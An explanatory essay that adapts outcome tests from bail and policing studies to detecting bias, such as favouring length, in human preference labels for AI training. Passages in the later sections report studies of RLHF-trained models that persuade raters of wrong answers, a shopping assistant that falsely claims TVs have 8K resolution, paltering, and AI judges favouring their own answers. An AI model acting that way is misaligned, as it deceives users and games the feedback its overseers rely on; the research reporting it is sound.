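Where raters judged different pairs, the analyst needs a record of who made each choice, which only some existing datasets include. The analyst also needs many labels from each rater. After 100 labels, a rater's rate of choosing the longer response is still uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so two raters with the same threshold can look as different as A and B. The assignment must also stay random in practice. If raters can skip pairs they find difficult, or if the company sends medical questions to doctors, differences between raters may reflect differences between their pairs.

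Arnold and colleagues had to assume that judges affect rearrests only by deciding whom to release. The equivalent assumption is safer for raters, because a rater's choice cannot change which response is more accurate.

### Monotonicity and skill

The calculation also requires *monotonicity*, which means that the rater who is readier to pick longer responses is readier on every pair. Suppose instead that Rater B likes long explanations but prefers short code. When both raters judge the same 1,000 pairs, B alone picks the longer response in 200 of them, and A alone picks it in another 100, mostly code. B still picks it 100 times more often overall. If the longer response is more accurate in 90 of the 200 pairs (45%) and 60 of the 100 (60%), the formula gives

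(90 − 60) / (200 − 100) = 30%

This is lower than the true rate in either set of disputed pairs.

Arnold and colleagues found that some judges ranked as more lenient with one race than with the other. They measured leniency separately for each race, so they needed monotonicity to hold only within each race. An analyst could also test code and prose separately. If raters judge the same pairs, the analyst can check monotonicity directly, because nearly all their disagreements should run in one direction, apart from a few caused by careless clicks.

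Differences in skill are harder to deal with. Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, notes that judges probably differ in how well they predict misconduct, and if so, their marginal cases differ too. This can be misleading, as an extreme example with raters shows. Suppose the longer response is more accurate in 700 of 1,000 pairs. An expert rater always recognises the more accurate response, so picks the longer one 700 times. A novice cannot tell which response is more accurate but knows that longer ones usually are, so picks the longer one all 1,000 times.

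Both raters use a threshold of 0.5, but the novice's 300 extra choices of the longer response are all wrong. The marginal rate therefore appears to be 0%, which looks like an extreme bias towards length. Monotonicity holds, because the novice picks the longer response wherever the expert does, but the disputed pairs are not marginal for either rater. Giving both raters the same pairs does not solve this problem, so an analyst should compare raters of similar skill.

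Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, modelled differences in skill among New York judges, but that approach relies on assumptions about how skill varies. Hull also describes an ideal experiment in which researchers induce one judge to release slightly more or fewer defendants from a random set, which avoids comparing different judges. A labelling company could run something similar by offering a rater a small bonus for choosing the longer response in a random half of the pairs. The extra choices of longer responses would come mostly from pairs the rater found close. The bonus would have to be small, and the analyst would need to check that it didn't make the rater less careful.

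### When decision-makers weigh something else

*On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* (Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy, 2020) shows that even an analyst who identifies the marginal cases perfectly may learn nothing about bias from them when decision-makers care about anything besides the outcome the analyst measures.

Consider a judge who ignores race but worries that detention costs people their jobs. The judge releases employed defendants with up to a 30% risk of rearrest and unemployed defendants with up to a 20% risk. Employment is equally common among white and Black defendants. But suppose most employed Black defendants have risks well below 30%, so that 80% of the marginal white defendants are employed and only 20% of the marginal Black defendants are. The marginal rearrest rates are then

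white: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 20% = 28%

Black: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 20% = 22%

The test indicates bias against Black defendants, although the judge applies the same rule to everyone. It gives this wrong result even though the omitted factor, employment, is unrelated to race. Analysts usually worry about omitted factors that are correlated with race.

Canay and colleagues describe the problem with two versions of the Roy model, which began as a 1951 theory of how workers choose occupations. Let r be a defendant's race and v everything else about the defendant that the judge can see and the analyst cannot. Let E(Y | r, v) be the expected effect of release on misconduct, which here is the chance of rearrest. In the *generalized Roy model*, judge z releases the defendant if

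E(Y | r, v) ≤ τ(z, r, v)

The limit τ is the highest risk the judge will accept, and it can depend on anything the judge sees. In the *extended Roy model*, the judge releases the defendant if

E(Y | r, v) ≤ τ(z, r)

Now the limit can differ between judges and between races, but not with any characteristic the analyst can't observe. Every marginal defendant of a given race who faces the same judge has the same risk, τ(z, r). So for each judge, the gap in marginal outcomes between races equals the gap in the judge's limits, and the test is valid.

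Canay and colleagues prove that, in the generalized model, an unbiased judge can fail the test and a biased judge can pass it. The test can even indicate bias against the wrong group. Random assignment and monotonicity do not prevent these errors, because they only help to find the marginal cases.

The extended model makes strong assumptions. As Canay and colleagues explain, it rules out prejudice against a defendant's accent or weight, and racial prejudice that is stronger against some members of a group than others. It also rules out errors in predicting or recording misconduct that vary with a defendant's other characteristics, and any concern for jobs, families or the severity of a possible crime. Much earlier work on outcome tests, including Knowles and colleagues' model of police searches, assumes some version of it.

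The extended model can be tested against data because it implies that judges who release more defendants have higher limits, so their marginal defendants must be riskier. Canay and colleagues observe that in the bail study's estimates, the marginal rearrest rate is roughly flat for Black defendants as leniency rises and may even fall for white defendants. The estimates are noisy, so this evidence against the model is only suggestive.

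Another of the bail study's results is hard to reconcile with the extended model. Arnold and colleagues report that marginal Black defendants were less risky than the average released Black defendant. If judges had applied a single limit to accurate estimates of rearrest risk, the marginal defendants would have been the riskiest people they released. Arnold and colleagues take this as a sign that judges made substantial errors in predicting risk.

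Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, reply that their critics define bias too narrowly. They imagine a judge who is stricter with everyone from a particular postcode because 99% of the defendants from there are Black. This judge treats Black and white defendants from the same postcode alike, and so is unbiased under Canay and colleagues' definition, despite the racial motive. Arnold and colleagues instead call judges biased if they accept more risk from marginal white defendants than from marginal Black defendants, even if the two groups differ in other ways. The test is valid under this definition, but the judge who cares about jobs also counts as biased.

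### Accuracy, tone and safety in one judgment

Developers often ask raters to weigh accuracy, tone and safety together, and raters who follow those instructions fit the generalized model.

Suppose a rater has no preference about length but will give up some accuracy for a kinder tone. When the longer response is the kinder one, the rater picks it if m is at least 0.3. When the shorter response is kinder, the rater picks the longer one only if m is at least 0.7. Each is the kinder one in half the pairs, regardless of which is more accurate. But shorter responses are usually more accurate in this pool, so four times as many pairs have m near 0.3 as near 0.7. Among the marginal pairs, the longer response is more accurate in

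0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%

An analyst who graded only accuracy would wrongly conclude that the rater favours length. They could correct the mistake by splitting the pairs by tone, because the marginal rates would then be 30% and 70%, equally far from 50%. This works only for considerations the analyst thinks of and can measure.

Safety causes a further problem because some mistakes are much worse than others. A rater might sensibly reject a response that is probably more accurate but has a small chance of giving dangerous advice. Canay and colleagues make a similar point about bail. A judge may worry far more about the murder of a witness than about a missed court date, but both count equally in a record of whether any misconduct occurred.

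### What the test can still reject

Hull argues that the marginal outcome test is useful even without the extended Roy model, because it can reject the claim that a decision-maker ranks cases by an accurate estimate of the outcome they are supposed to consider and applies the same cutoff to both groups.

Let S be whatever the decision-maker notices about a case besides its group. If the claim is true, a case is marginal when

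E(Y | group, S) = t

Because the estimates are accurate, the average outcome among marginal cases is t in both groups. If the averages differ, the claim is false whatever S contains, so the analyst does not need to know what the decision-maker noticed. A rater who skims and misses a detail can still pass, as long as their estimates are accurate given what they did notice.

The judge who cares about jobs fails this test, which correctly shows that the judge is not ranking defendants by rearrest risk alone. Hull calls every such failure racial bias, whether it comes from prejudice, mistaken beliefs or attention to some other outcome. Canay and colleagues use the term much more narrowly, which explains most of their disagreement with Hull.

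For raters, the meaning of the result depends on the instructions. If raters must consider only accuracy, and the longer response is more accurate in only 40% of marginal pairs, they are not doing what the developer asked. They may be misjudging accuracy or weighing something else. If the instructions also mention tone and safety, the same 40% might be exactly what the developer wanted. Failing the test therefore shows that raters departed from the instructions only when the task has a single criterion. Even then, it does not prove that length is the cause, since raters may respond to tone even when told to ignore it. A developer who cares about all three qualities could ask about each separately and combine the answers.

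Passing the test proves less than failing it, because errors and outside considerations can cancel out at the margin. Checking how the marginal rate changes from rater to rater can reveal more. If raters share the same accurate estimates and differ only in their thresholds, the more readily they pick longer responses, the less often their extra choices should be right. Suppose a third rater, C, picks the longer response in 750 of 1,000 pairs and is right in 510 of them. The choices C adds to B's are right 30% of the time, down from 40% for those B adds to A's, as expected. If C were right in 540 of the 750, the added choices would be right 60% of the time. Sampling error aside, different thresholds alone could not explain that increase.

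Canay and colleagues caution that the expected pattern does not establish the extended model, because people who weigh several considerations can produce it too.

Unequal marginal outcomes can also be desirable. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021), in *Outcome Tests for Policies*, study rule-makers who announce a policy that people then adapt to. A fair rule-maker anticipates this, and the best policy can produce different marginal outcomes for different groups. Developers are in a similar position when they write instructions for raters. They might tell raters to penalise length slightly so that the model learns not to pad its answers. The raters would then pass over some longer responses that were a little more accurate, and an analyst would find a threshold above 0.5 even though the raters were doing what the developer intended.

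### A bias that all raters share

Another approach compares groups of decision-makers without trying to identify marginal cases. *An Alternative Test of Racial Prejudice in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Anwar and Fang, 2006) applies it to state troopers in Florida. If troopers of both races are unprejudiced, and white troopers search white drivers more often than Black troopers do, then white troopers should also search Black drivers more often. The ranking of the two groups' search success rates should also be the same for drivers of both races. Anwar and Fang found that troopers of different races searched differently, but found no evidence that one group was more prejudiced than the other.

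Their test can detect only *relative* prejudice. Suppose raters at two labelling companies approve responses one at a time, using these thresholds for the chance that a response is correct.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for long responses | 45% | 55% |
| Threshold for short responses | 55% | 65% |

Both companies' raters are ten points more lenient towards long responses than short ones. But Company A's raters are more lenient than Company B's towards both, so the companies' ranking is the same for long and short responses and the test does not detect this bias. If Company B's threshold for long responses fell to 40%, the ranking would reverse for long responses only. The test could then show that at least one company's raters treated long and short responses differently, but not which company's.

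This seems to have happened in the bail data. Arnold and colleagues found no bias when they applied Anwar and Fang's test, but their own method produced similar estimates of bias against Black defendants for white and Black judges, though with wide ranges. There was no *relative* prejudice to detect because both groups of judges apparently had the same bias. *An Absolute Test of Racial Prejudice* (2022) avoids this limitation by estimating the standard of evidence each officer applies to drivers of different races.

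Any check that only compares raters with one another, including the agreement checks described earlier and the removal of outliers, also misses bias that all raters share. If every rater picks the longer response once it has a 40% chance of being more accurate, perhaps because of unclear guidelines or tiring working conditions, comparing them reveals no difference.

The marginal outcome test can detect a shared bias because it uses differences between raters only to find the close pairs, and uses expert grades to determine which response was better. Suppose raters' thresholds range from 0.30 to 0.40. In the pairs they disagree on, the longer response will be more accurate only 30% to 40% of the time. With enough graded pairs, this would show that every rater except perhaps the one with the highest threshold favours length.

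The test needs some variation in thresholds. If every rater had a threshold of 0.40, comparing raters would reveal no marginal pairs, though offering a bonus for longer responses still could. The test also needs expert graders who do not share the raters' bias. If the graders also favour length, they will mark many of the raters' mistakes as correct, and the test will miss the bias.

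## What can serve as the outcome of a preference label

The expert graders in the examples so far always knew which response was more accurate. A real auditor has to find this out without relying on the judgment being tested. Depending on the task, the auditor might run the code, look up the fact, ask a judge who is more expert or takes more time, or wait to see what happened to the person who relied on the response. For some questions, none of these methods will show which response was better.

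### Checkable results

Correctness can serve as the outcome when it can be checked, as with a sum or a program that has tests. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems, factual questions and programming tasks to study AI judges' tendency to prefer their own answers to those of other models. They measured accuracy on pairs in which exactly one answer was correct, as in the pairwise example. Earlier studies had mostly used open-ended tasks, where nobody could tell whether a judge chose its own answer because it was better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes the same criticism of early tests.

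When Qwen2.5-72B, the strongest judge in the study, preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem, that answer was correct about 97% of the time. But in pairs where its own answer was the wrong one, it still chose that answer 86% of the time, which Chen and colleagues call harmful self-preference. The 86% is hard to interpret because, across all the pairs, the model's own answer was probably the correct one in most cases. Inframarginality is therefore a problem even when the true result is known. A neutral judge whose answers are nearly always right needs strong evidence before choosing the alternative, so it will often choose its own answer when that answer is wrong.

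Checks also tend to cover only part of what raters judge. Code can pass every test and still be unreadable, and a correct number can come with a confusing explanation. A check may also be too easy. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' experiment on persuasive models, each problem had 34 tests on average, while raters typically wrote two or three simple ones. An auditor who ran only two or three tests would accept many of the same faulty programs the raters did.

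### Slower and more expert judges

When no mechanical check exists, an auditor can ask someone with more time or knowledge than the rater. The other half of that experiment used questions about passages several thousand words long. Three to five people with no time limit had determined the correct answers, while the raters had three minutes.

However, experts often disagree. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons for which two crowdworkers and two screened experts gave ratings. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons. In some of these cases, one expert may have preferred a response while the other called a tie, but a single expert's verdict is clearly a noisy outcome.

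Random mistakes by the grader make a bias harder to detect but don't reverse its apparent direction. If a grader is wrong on a random 20% of pairs, a ten-point gap between two outcome rates shrinks to six points. An audit that needed about 600 graded pairs would then need about 2,000. Mistakes in the same direction as the raters' are a bigger problem, as a later example shows.

### What happened to the user

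A response can also be judged by its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained AI shopping assistants and scored each conversation by what the customer bought. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when a suitable product was available for $400 scored 0.8.

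When the assistant learned from ratings given right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the purchase score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. Ratings given after the customer saw the result of the purchase produced more honest assistants. A language model played the customers and raters in most of these experiments, though Liang and colleagues also ran a study with people.

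Measuring the consequences of a response can reveal harm that a fact-check would miss. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) used the same kind of purchase score to study paltering, which means misleading someone with statements that are literally true. After RLHF, paltering harmed customers' decisions nearly twice as much as before.

Outside a simulated shop, consequences take time to appear and have many causes. People may also disagree about whether a consequence was bad. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that Claude users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations flagged as having moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Some of those users might come to regret relying on the model so heavily, but others may have wanted to defer to it.

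### Questions with no agreed answer

No later outcome will show which of two poems was better, or how firmly an assistant should state an opinion on abortion. An auditor can still check whether raters are consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the variation in each person's harm ratings within a theme to the variation expected by chance. Most people were more consistent than chance, and consistency varied gradually across raters, with no separate cluster of unreliable ones.

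Consistency is a poor substitute for an outcome. A rater who always picks the longer poem is consistent, and one who changes their mind after a second reading may be judging more carefully.

### Selective labels in bail and lending

Even when economists agree on the outcome, they usually see it only for cases decided one way. A court learns whether a released defendant commits another offence, but not whether a detained one would have. Lakkaraju and colleagues named this the *selective labels* problem in 2017.

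D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. Its records showed whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had approved but the software would have refused. There were no repayment records for loans that an officer had refused but the software would have approved, because those loans were never made.

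Suppose officers approve 600 of 1,000 loan applications, and 60 of those borrowers default. The software would approve the same 600 and another 100 that the officers refused. Its default rate could be from 9%, if all the extra borrowers repaid, to 23%, if none did. More records from the same officers would not narrow that range. D'Amour explains that a randomised trial can show whether officers decide better with the software's advice than without it. But the trial gives only a range for software that decides alone, because nobody has made the loans that only the software would approve.

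A grader can score the rejected response as well as the chosen one, so preference data don't have this gap. Ibrahim and colleagues could likewise follow conference papers after they were rejected.

### Risk-adjusted regression

Grades for both responses supply the outcomes that Jung and colleagues' risk-adjusted regression needs. The method has three steps.

1. Estimate each case's chance of a given outcome from everything on record, including its group.
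2. Compare decisions across groups, adjusting for that estimate and nothing else.
3. Repeat the calculation under different assumptions about information missing from the records.

They applied it to 2.2 million stops of pedestrians in New York, where police may frisk someone they think is armed. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped, 57% of the Black people and 58% of the Hispanic people, so the odds of a frisk were about 1.7 times as high for the two minority groups. Adjusting for every recorded detail reduced this ratio to about 1.2. Adjusting only for the estimated chance of finding a weapon gave a substantially higher ratio than 1.2. This makes sense because the white people police stopped were more likely to be armed, at an estimated 2.7% compared with 1.5% for Black people and 1.7% for Hispanic people.

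Jung and colleagues also simulated officers who ignored race but relied on details that were poor guides to whether someone was armed. Among people with the same risk, the odds of a frisk were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for the minority groups. The regression with every control showed almost no gap because it adjusted for the details that caused the disparity. Risk-adjusted regression recovered the gap almost exactly.

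For preference data, an auditor could grade a random sample of pairs, each with one longer and one shorter response. The auditor would use the grades to train a model that predicts m, the chance that the longer response is better, and then fit

log(P(longer chosen) / P(shorter chosen)) = θ + β · log(m / (1 − m))

The coefficient β measures how strongly choices follow quality, and θ measures any remaining pull of length. If θ is zero, raters split evenly when the two responses are equally likely to be better. They are otherwise evenly split at

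m = 1 / (1 + e^(θ/β))

With invented values of θ = 0.4 and β = 1, that point is 0.40. The table compares these raters with a second set who have θ = 0.

| Chance that the longer response is better | Longer chosen, θ = 0 | Longer chosen, θ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 27% |
| 40% | 40% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 80% | 80% | 86% |

In New York, officers could find a weapon only if they frisked someone. Jung and colleagues therefore had to assume that, among people who looked alike in the records, those who were frisked were no more likely to be armed than those who weren't. An auditor who grades a random sample of pairs, regardless of which response the rater chose, doesn't need that assumption to estimate m.

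Raters may still notice something the prediction model misses, which brings back the problem of inframarginality. Suppose the model estimates m at 50% for a large set of pairs. A neutral rater who reads them closely sees that the longer response is 90% likely to be better in a fifth of them and 40% likely in the rest, which averages 50%. This rater picks the longer response in only 20% of the pairs, so the regression would show a strong lean towards brevity.

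The third step of the method is meant for this situation. The auditor assumes an unrecorded yes-or-no clue exists and tries different values for how common it is, how much it affects raters' choices and how much it affects which response is better. If only an implausibly strong clue could explain θ, the apparent lean is probably real.

### Pairs missing from the audit

Grading both responses doesn't help with pairs that never reach the auditor. Developers choose which requests and responses to show raters, so an audit of those pairs may not apply to others. Pairs without a winner are also often removed, because most statistical models of preference need one. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 comparisons after removing ties and pairs in which the rater thought both responses were bad.

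Another common filter removes items on which people disagree. *BenchPreS* (2026), a test of whether AI models know when to apply a user's stored preferences, kept only items on which all three annotators agreed. This is sensible for a benchmark that needs clear answers, but in an audit for bias it would remove the close cases, which contain most of the evidence.

The earlier rater with a threshold of 0.4 was right 70% of the time when choosing the longer response and 80% of the time when choosing the shorter one. If cleaning removes every pair with m between 0.3 and 0.7, the rater is right 85% of the time in both directions, and the outcome test no longer shows any bias.

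An auditor who keeps the disputed pairs has to decide how to count them. *Whose Gold?* reports that one hypothetical rule for breaking ties substantially changed a ranking of AI models, while the opposite rule did not. The difference arose because raters had chosen the second response 1.78 times as often as the first. The auditor could report results under both rules, or count a tie as half a win for each response.

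The selective labels problem also returns if the outcome is what happens after a user sees a response. When a user saw only one response, the developer can't observe what would have happened after the other. To compare the two, the developer would have to show them to different users at random.

### When the checker shares the bias

Suppose a rater and a checker see the same evidence, and both pick the longer response whenever m is at least 0.4. They agree on every pair, so the rater appears to be right 100% of the time, whether they choose the longer or the shorter response, and the outcome test detects no bias.

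If the checker leaned more strongly than the rater, the result would be misleading. In the table, the rater's threshold stays at 0.4, m is spread evenly, and the checker's threshold varies.

| Checker's threshold | Checker agrees when the rater chose the longer | Checker agrees when the rater chose the shorter | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (neutral) | 83% | 100% | The rater favours length |
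| 0.4 | 100% | 100% | No bias |
| 0.3 | 100% | 75% | The rater favours brevity |

Risk-adjusted regression has the same weakness. If the graders favour length, a model trained on their grades will overestimate m, and the regression will attribute part of the raters' preference for length to quality. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* challenges the common advice to give a risk model every available variable. Here the auditor could leave length out of the model, but would then lose any information it provides about how complete an answer is.

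Agreement between people and an AI judge can't rule out a shared bias either. In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) propose a way to decide whether an AI model can replace a human annotator. They repeatedly draw three human labels for each item, swap one for the model's label, and pass the model if agreement doesn't fall by more than a small margin. They state that the test "cannot detect errors that the LLM shares with the human annotators".

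They could check their test against known answers for one of their 20 datasets, a collection of labelled pictures. Of the nine combinations of model and prompting method that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This supports using the test for pictures, which the average annotator labelled correctly 94% of the time, but most of their datasets of preferences between AI outputs had very low human agreement and no known answers.

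The programming task in Wen and colleagues' experiment shows how large shared errors can be. Raters' verdicts correlated at 0.63 with one another, but only at 0.49 with whether the program was correct. If the raters had made their mistakes independently, their verdicts would have correlated with one another at only about 0.49 × 0.49 = 0.24. Much of their agreement must therefore have come from something other than whether the program was correct. One likely source is that raters used similar simple tests, because their verdicts correlated at 0.59 with whether a program passed the two easiest tests.

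### Building an outcome from smaller checks

An auditor can sometimes split a judgment into parts instead of relying on another overall impression. A summary is usually defined as faithful only if the original document supports every sentence in it. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that people also accept summaries that are mostly right. They had five AI judges check each sentence separately and combined the results into a minimum, which is 1 if every sentence passes and 0 otherwise, and a mean, which is the share of sentences that pass. They then measured which correlated more strongly with people's verdicts on whole summaries.

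The table shows why this can reveal a bias. In this invented example, each summary has three sentences, each sentence independently has an 80% chance of being supported, and the sentence checks make no errors.

| Rater | Correlation with the minimum | Correlation with the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts only if all three sentences are supported | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Accepts if at least two are supported | 0.35 | 0.73 |
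| Tries to require all three, but overlooks half of the unsupported sentences | 0.62 | 0.63 |

Zhang and colleagues prove that, with accurate sentence checks, the labels of a rater who applies the strict rule must correlate more strongly with the minimum than with the mean. If the labels correlate at least as strongly with the mean, they don't follow the rule. The checks can contain some errors, but too many would make the comparison unreliable, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 while lowering the mean only slightly. They calculated how much error was acceptable for each benchmark, labelled sentences from 100 summaries by hand, and found that all five judges were accurate enough.

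The mean correlated more strongly than the minimum for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five judges on the other two. Zhang and colleagues also read some summaries labeled "faithful" that contained a sentence all five judges had flagged. They confirmed that 61 of the 78 flagged sentences were unsupported.

The confirmed errors are the most persuasive evidence. One of the two benchmarks with consistent results, HaluEval, mostly pairs news sites' own summaries with false versions written by an AI model, so its labels are weak evidence about human raters. In the other, more than half of the sentences checked by hand were fragments or too unclear to label. A further limit, shown in the last row of the table, is that raters who understand the rule but read carelessly can produce the same pattern as raters who think mostly right is good enough.

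### How raters compare with the truth

In Wen and colleagues' 2024 experiment, raters earned more for correct verdicts, and those judging programs could run the code. Even so, their error rate on programs rose from 31% to 46% after the model was trained with RLHF. On reading questions with two possible answers, it rose from 43% to 58.5% with one of the two reward models, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

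Adding raters makes the majority label less accurate when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives the chance that a majority of three is correct as p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is each person's chance of being correct and their errors are independent. If p is 41.5%, as the reading task implies, the majority would be right 37% of the time.

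More recent studies look at citations, which give a reader a quick reason to trust an answer. One possible outcome is whether the cited source supports the text, which readers can check but few do. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes between AI systems that search the web. Citations that supported the claim made a response more likely to win (coefficient 0.29), but irrelevant citations had almost the same effect (0.27). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Users seem to have rewarded the presence of a citation rather than the support it gave.

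Researchers judging answers about scientific literature were more discerning. *SciArena* (2025) found that supporting citations helped a response win and irrelevant ones hurt it. Hou and colleagues later analysed data from the same platform, adjusting for length and content. For each standard deviation of difference, a response with more citations than the other response was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one with a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely to win. In a second, much smaller dataset, experts also penalised responses whose citations did not match the reference list.

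The data could support an outcome test, although these coefficients don't reveal a threshold. An auditor could take pairs in which one response has more citations, check the sources, and compare how often raters were right when they chose that response with how often they were right when they chose the other.

### Why not train on the outcomes?

If an auditor can find out which response was really better, a developer could train the model on that result and ignore the raters. Developers already do this for much of mathematics and programming, where responses are easy to check. But when each check takes an hour of an expert's time, they can check only a few responses.

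A small checked sample can still be enough for an audit. About 600 graded pairs can be enough to detect a ten-point gap between outcome rates, while the InstructGPT project collected at least 200,000 pairs. If experts can judge every kind of pair in the dataset, the auditor can have them grade a random sample of the whole. If some pairs can't be checked, the auditor has to assume that raters show the same bias on them as on the checkable ones.

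Most of the evidence for this carry-over assumption is indirect. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions. Training a language model against it made wrong answers to reading questions more convincing to a different set of people. The features that won open-ended votes therefore seem to have been persuasive on a checkable task too. The experiment does not show which features were responsible, or that any one rater would favour them on both tasks.

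Liang and colleagues found that a model trained only on shopping conversations with immediate feedback also became less accurate on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is evidence that harm to a model can spread from one task to another. The result provides little evidence about whether human raters carry a bias between tasks, because a language model supplied the feedback.

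*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes dividing labelling errors into item ambiguity, stable differences between people, and momentary lapses. It assumes that the stable differences persist across tasks. But a bias that every rater shares is not a difference between people, so it would appear as a property of the items, and the framework gives no reason to expect it on items of another kind.

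A correction based on *Search Arena*'s users would be wrong for *SciArena*'s researchers, who penalised the irrelevant citations that the users rewarded. The two studies involved different people doing different tasks, so comparing them cannot show whether the same person would judge citations differently on a different task.

Error rates are especially unlikely to carry over. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports that people missed fewer target cases and raised more false alarms as those cases became more common. A neutral rater with a fixed threshold t would do the same, because a case is more likely to be genuine, and so more likely to pass the threshold, when genuine cases are common. An auditor should therefore ask whether t carries over, rather than the error rates.

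None of these studies followed the same raters from checkable pairs to uncheckable ones, and nobody could measure t on the uncheckable pairs anyway. An auditor can at least test the assumption across several kinds of checkable pair, mixed into the raters' ordinary work so that they don't know which pairs will be graded. If the threshold for longer responses came out near 0.40 for code, factual questions and summaries alike, the auditor could reasonably suspect a similar lean in career advice. If it were 0.40 for code and 0.55 for summaries, the auditor would have no good basis for guessing about career advice.

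## Prejudice, mistaken belief or a different value: what a detected gap means

Suppose an auditor finds that a group of raters will choose a hedged answer, one that admits uncertainty, only when it is at least 60% likely to be the more accurate one. A neutral rater would need only 50%, and the finding doesn't explain the extra ten points. The raters may dislike hedging, or they may overestimate how often hedged answers are wrong. Showing them accurate figures might correct a mistaken belief but would probably not change a dislike.

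### Taste, accurate inference and mistaken belief

Economists classify unequal treatment by its source. In taste-based discrimination, the decision-maker prefers one group. In statistical discrimination, the decision-maker uses group membership as a clue to something they can't observe, and may be wrong about how informative that clue is.

| Source | An employer | A rater told to pick the more accurate answer |
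|---|---|---|
| Taste | Would rather not hire from a group, even at some cost in productivity | Dislikes hedging, and passes over some hedged answers that are probably more accurate |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | Can't observe an applicant's productivity, so relies partly on the group's true average | Can't check every fact, so correctly treats length as a sign of care |
| Inaccurate statistical discrimination | Relies on a false idea of the group's average | Wrongly thinks that confident answers are more often accurate |

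Hull's definition of bias, described earlier, covers both taste and mistaken belief. Most economists have paid little attention to mistaken beliefs. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination. About 62% discussed whether the discrimination came from tastes or beliefs, but fewer than 7% tested whether the beliefs were wrong.

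### How a taste and a mistaken belief produce the same choices

Bohren and colleagues show why this omission matters with a model of hiring. An employer sees an applicant's test score, which is a noisy measure of productivity, and combines it with a belief about the average productivity of the applicant's group. The employer hires anyone whose expected productivity reaches a threshold u. The lowest score that gets an applicant hired is then

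cutoff = ((τ + η) / η) · u − (τ / η) · μ

Here μ is the average productivity the employer believes the group has, τ is how tightly the group's productivity clusters around that average, and η is the precision of the test. In the example, τ is 0.5 and η is 2 for both groups. For group M, the employer has a threshold of 6 and believes the average is 5, so the cutoff is 6.25.

Suppose two employers both require a score of 6.75 from group F. One believes that group F's average is also 5, but demands an expected productivity of 6.4 from its members. The other applies the same threshold of 6 to everyone, but believes that group F's average is only 3. They hire the same people, so nobody could tell from their decisions which one is prejudiced.

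Data on outcomes don't solve the problem. Suppose group F's true average is 4.5. A researcher who knows this, and assumes that the employers know it too, would infer that both set a threshold of 6.3 for group F. The researcher would then find prejudice in the employer who has none and understate it in the other. Bohren and colleagues prove that outcome data can sometimes rule out accurate statistical discrimination but can't separate a taste from a mistaken belief.

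Two raters can be indistinguishable in the same way. Suppose each pair contains a hedged and a plain answer, and the hedged one is more accurate in half of all pairs. One rater knows this but dislikes hedging, so picks the hedged answer only when it is at least 60% likely to be more accurate. The other doesn't dislike hedging and picks whichever answer seems more accurate, but thinks hedged answers are more accurate in only 40% of pairs. Starting from 40% instead of 50% multiplies the odds by two-thirds, so when the text of a pair should lead a reader to odds of three to two, or 60%, this rater arrives at even odds. Both raters therefore start picking the hedged answer at the same point and make the same choices.

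### Giving people accurate information

Bohren and colleagues tested a way to separate the two explanations. They recruited 589 people from the United States and India to act as workers, who each answered 50 mathematics questions. Another 577 people acted as employers. Each employer saw the profiles of 20 workers, which gave age, sex, nationality and details such as a favourite film, and stated the most they would pay to hire each one. An employer who hired someone received one cent for each correct answer, so wages and scores are on the same scale.

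| | Average wage offer | Average correct answers | Employers' estimate of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers from India | 32.85 cents | 36.36 | 34.80 |
| Workers from the United States | 30.71 cents | 37.01 | 32.08 |

Employers offered Indian workers 2.14 cents more than American workers, although the Americans had answered slightly more questions correctly. If the employers' beliefs were accurate, as is usually assumed, this would be evidence of prejudice against Americans. But the employers believed that Indian workers had answered 2.72 more questions correctly, which is more than enough to explain the higher offers.

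The researchers then told employers each group's true average and asked them to make offers to ten more workers. The extra amount they offered Indian workers fell by half, to about 1.07 cents. The information should have made little difference if the employers had simply disliked hiring Americans.

Accurate information doesn't necessarily narrow the gap in offers between groups. Employers had offered men 1.05 cents more than women, while men had answered 3.32 more questions correctly on average. Once employers learned the true averages, the gap in offers widened to about 1.69 cents.

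The researchers didn't ask employers for their beliefs again after giving them the information, which is a weakness of the experiment. Another is that some employers may have changed their offers because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Practice is less likely to explain the changes, since offers hardly changed between the first ten profiles and the next ten.

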